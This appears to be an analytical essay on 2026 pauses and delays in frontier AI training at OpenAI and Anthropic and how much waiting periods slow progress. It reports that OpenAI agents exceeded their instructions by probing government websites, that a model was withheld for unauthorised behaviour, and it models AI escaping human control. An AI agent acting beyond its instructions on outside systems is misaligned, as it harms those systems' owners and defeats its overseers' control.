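| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Safety work had to keep up with faster progress |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites |
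| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, from November to at least January | Security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit |

OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have caused it. The pause followed the Hugging Face attack and signs that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Its new monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Some commentators suspected that OpenAI was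 using safety to excuse a training run that had gone badly, and 刘 notes that outsiders could hardly tell whether they were right.

The incidents on government websites were a more direct cause of the September pause than the essay. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing them, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The company expected to have to pause again. Three days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but did not meet its standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

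OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which would mean that the pause began several days before the announcement. OpenAI made the restart public only on 23 October, when it said it had tightened security and blocked the models' access to the internet (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Rivals could therefore have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still pausing. Such delays are a good reason to have evaluators who can report from inside the companies.

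Anthropic's delay is more closely connected to the call. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

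Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Moving these staff may slow progress more than a short delay does, because few people can do capabilities work. Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until its safeguards against misuse improved.

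That last pause came only after a major release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appeared the same month. The research group Epoch AI scored Fable 5.2 at 174 on an index that combines many tests, five points above the previous record, and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equal. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so customers saw no slowdown.

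The two companies also made different decisions about selling shares. OpenAI stayed private, while Anthropic went public about ten weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### What a 14-day wait achieves

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait than the 14 days Anthropic adopted, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, six waits would give people only 84 extra days.

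Even that overstates the delay, because he assumes that a lab makes no progress while it waits. Its researchers would keep working with the older model. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they would get one week's worth of its work done in two weeks, so a two-week wait would set the lab back one week. The last two columns of this table extend his calculation, using invented speeds.

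| Wait after each model | Total delay over six generations if research stops | If each new model would double research speed | If it would add a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

A waiting period therefore has the most effect when AI speeds up research a lot, which is when Amodei thinks it is most needed. Each cycle of AI helping to build better AI takes longer but still produces the same improvement. The wait could also help safety researchers catch up, since they may use new models during it.

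The longer waits could conflict with Amodei's own limit. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If each model doubled the speed of research, waits of 60 to 90 days would use up 6 to 9 months over six generations. A country could accept that only if Chinese labs slowed down too, or if a shortage of chips held them back.

### Did the loop overcome its own leaders?

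Someone could read these twelve weeks as proof that even the heads of the labs can't slow AI down. OpenAI resumed training within two weeks, spending plans grew, and both companies released record-breaking models. Perhaps the clearest sign of competitive pressure is that Amodei chose a 14-day wait, though he recommends at least 60 days. Häggström says Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that his competitors will do the same. A firm in a coordination game behaves this way when it doesn't trust the others.

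But the leaders never tried to stop. Amodei proposed slower progress in September, and in November he called a halt "infeasible and undesirable". If the labs did only a little less than they had wanted to, the self-reinforcing loop met little resistance. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry and encouraging others to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that this makes competitors race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

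Anthropic's delay could instead suggest that the loop is weaker than people thought, because the company put off a major training run in the middle of the race and investors did not punish it. Its shares rose by about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning Amodei announced the delay, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a company with long-term prospects may lose little value from a six-week delay. Amodei also made the announcement less than two weeks after the shares began trading, so people who bought at the start may not have known about the delay.

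Researchers may also be able to use one part of the loop, the competition for talent, to make AI companies more cautious. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Only Anthropic's own account supports this, but it is plausible because a few hundred people in the field are so hard to replace. This pressure would improve safety at rival labs more than it would slow them down.

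It is too early to tell whether the call has slowed the technology itself. Labs had probably done much of the work on November's models before September. The model that Anthropic delayed would not have reached customers until 2027 even without the delay, so released models' scores can't yet show whether the delay slowed progress.

The other links can already be judged. The president did not limit the pace of development, and the largest companies kept increasing their spending. OpenAI's actual pauses followed accidents and security problems, which suggests that incidents have so far slowed training more than agreement among executives has. Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a lab can slow down without an accident prompting it. In January the company has to decide whether to extend the delay while its rivals keep training.
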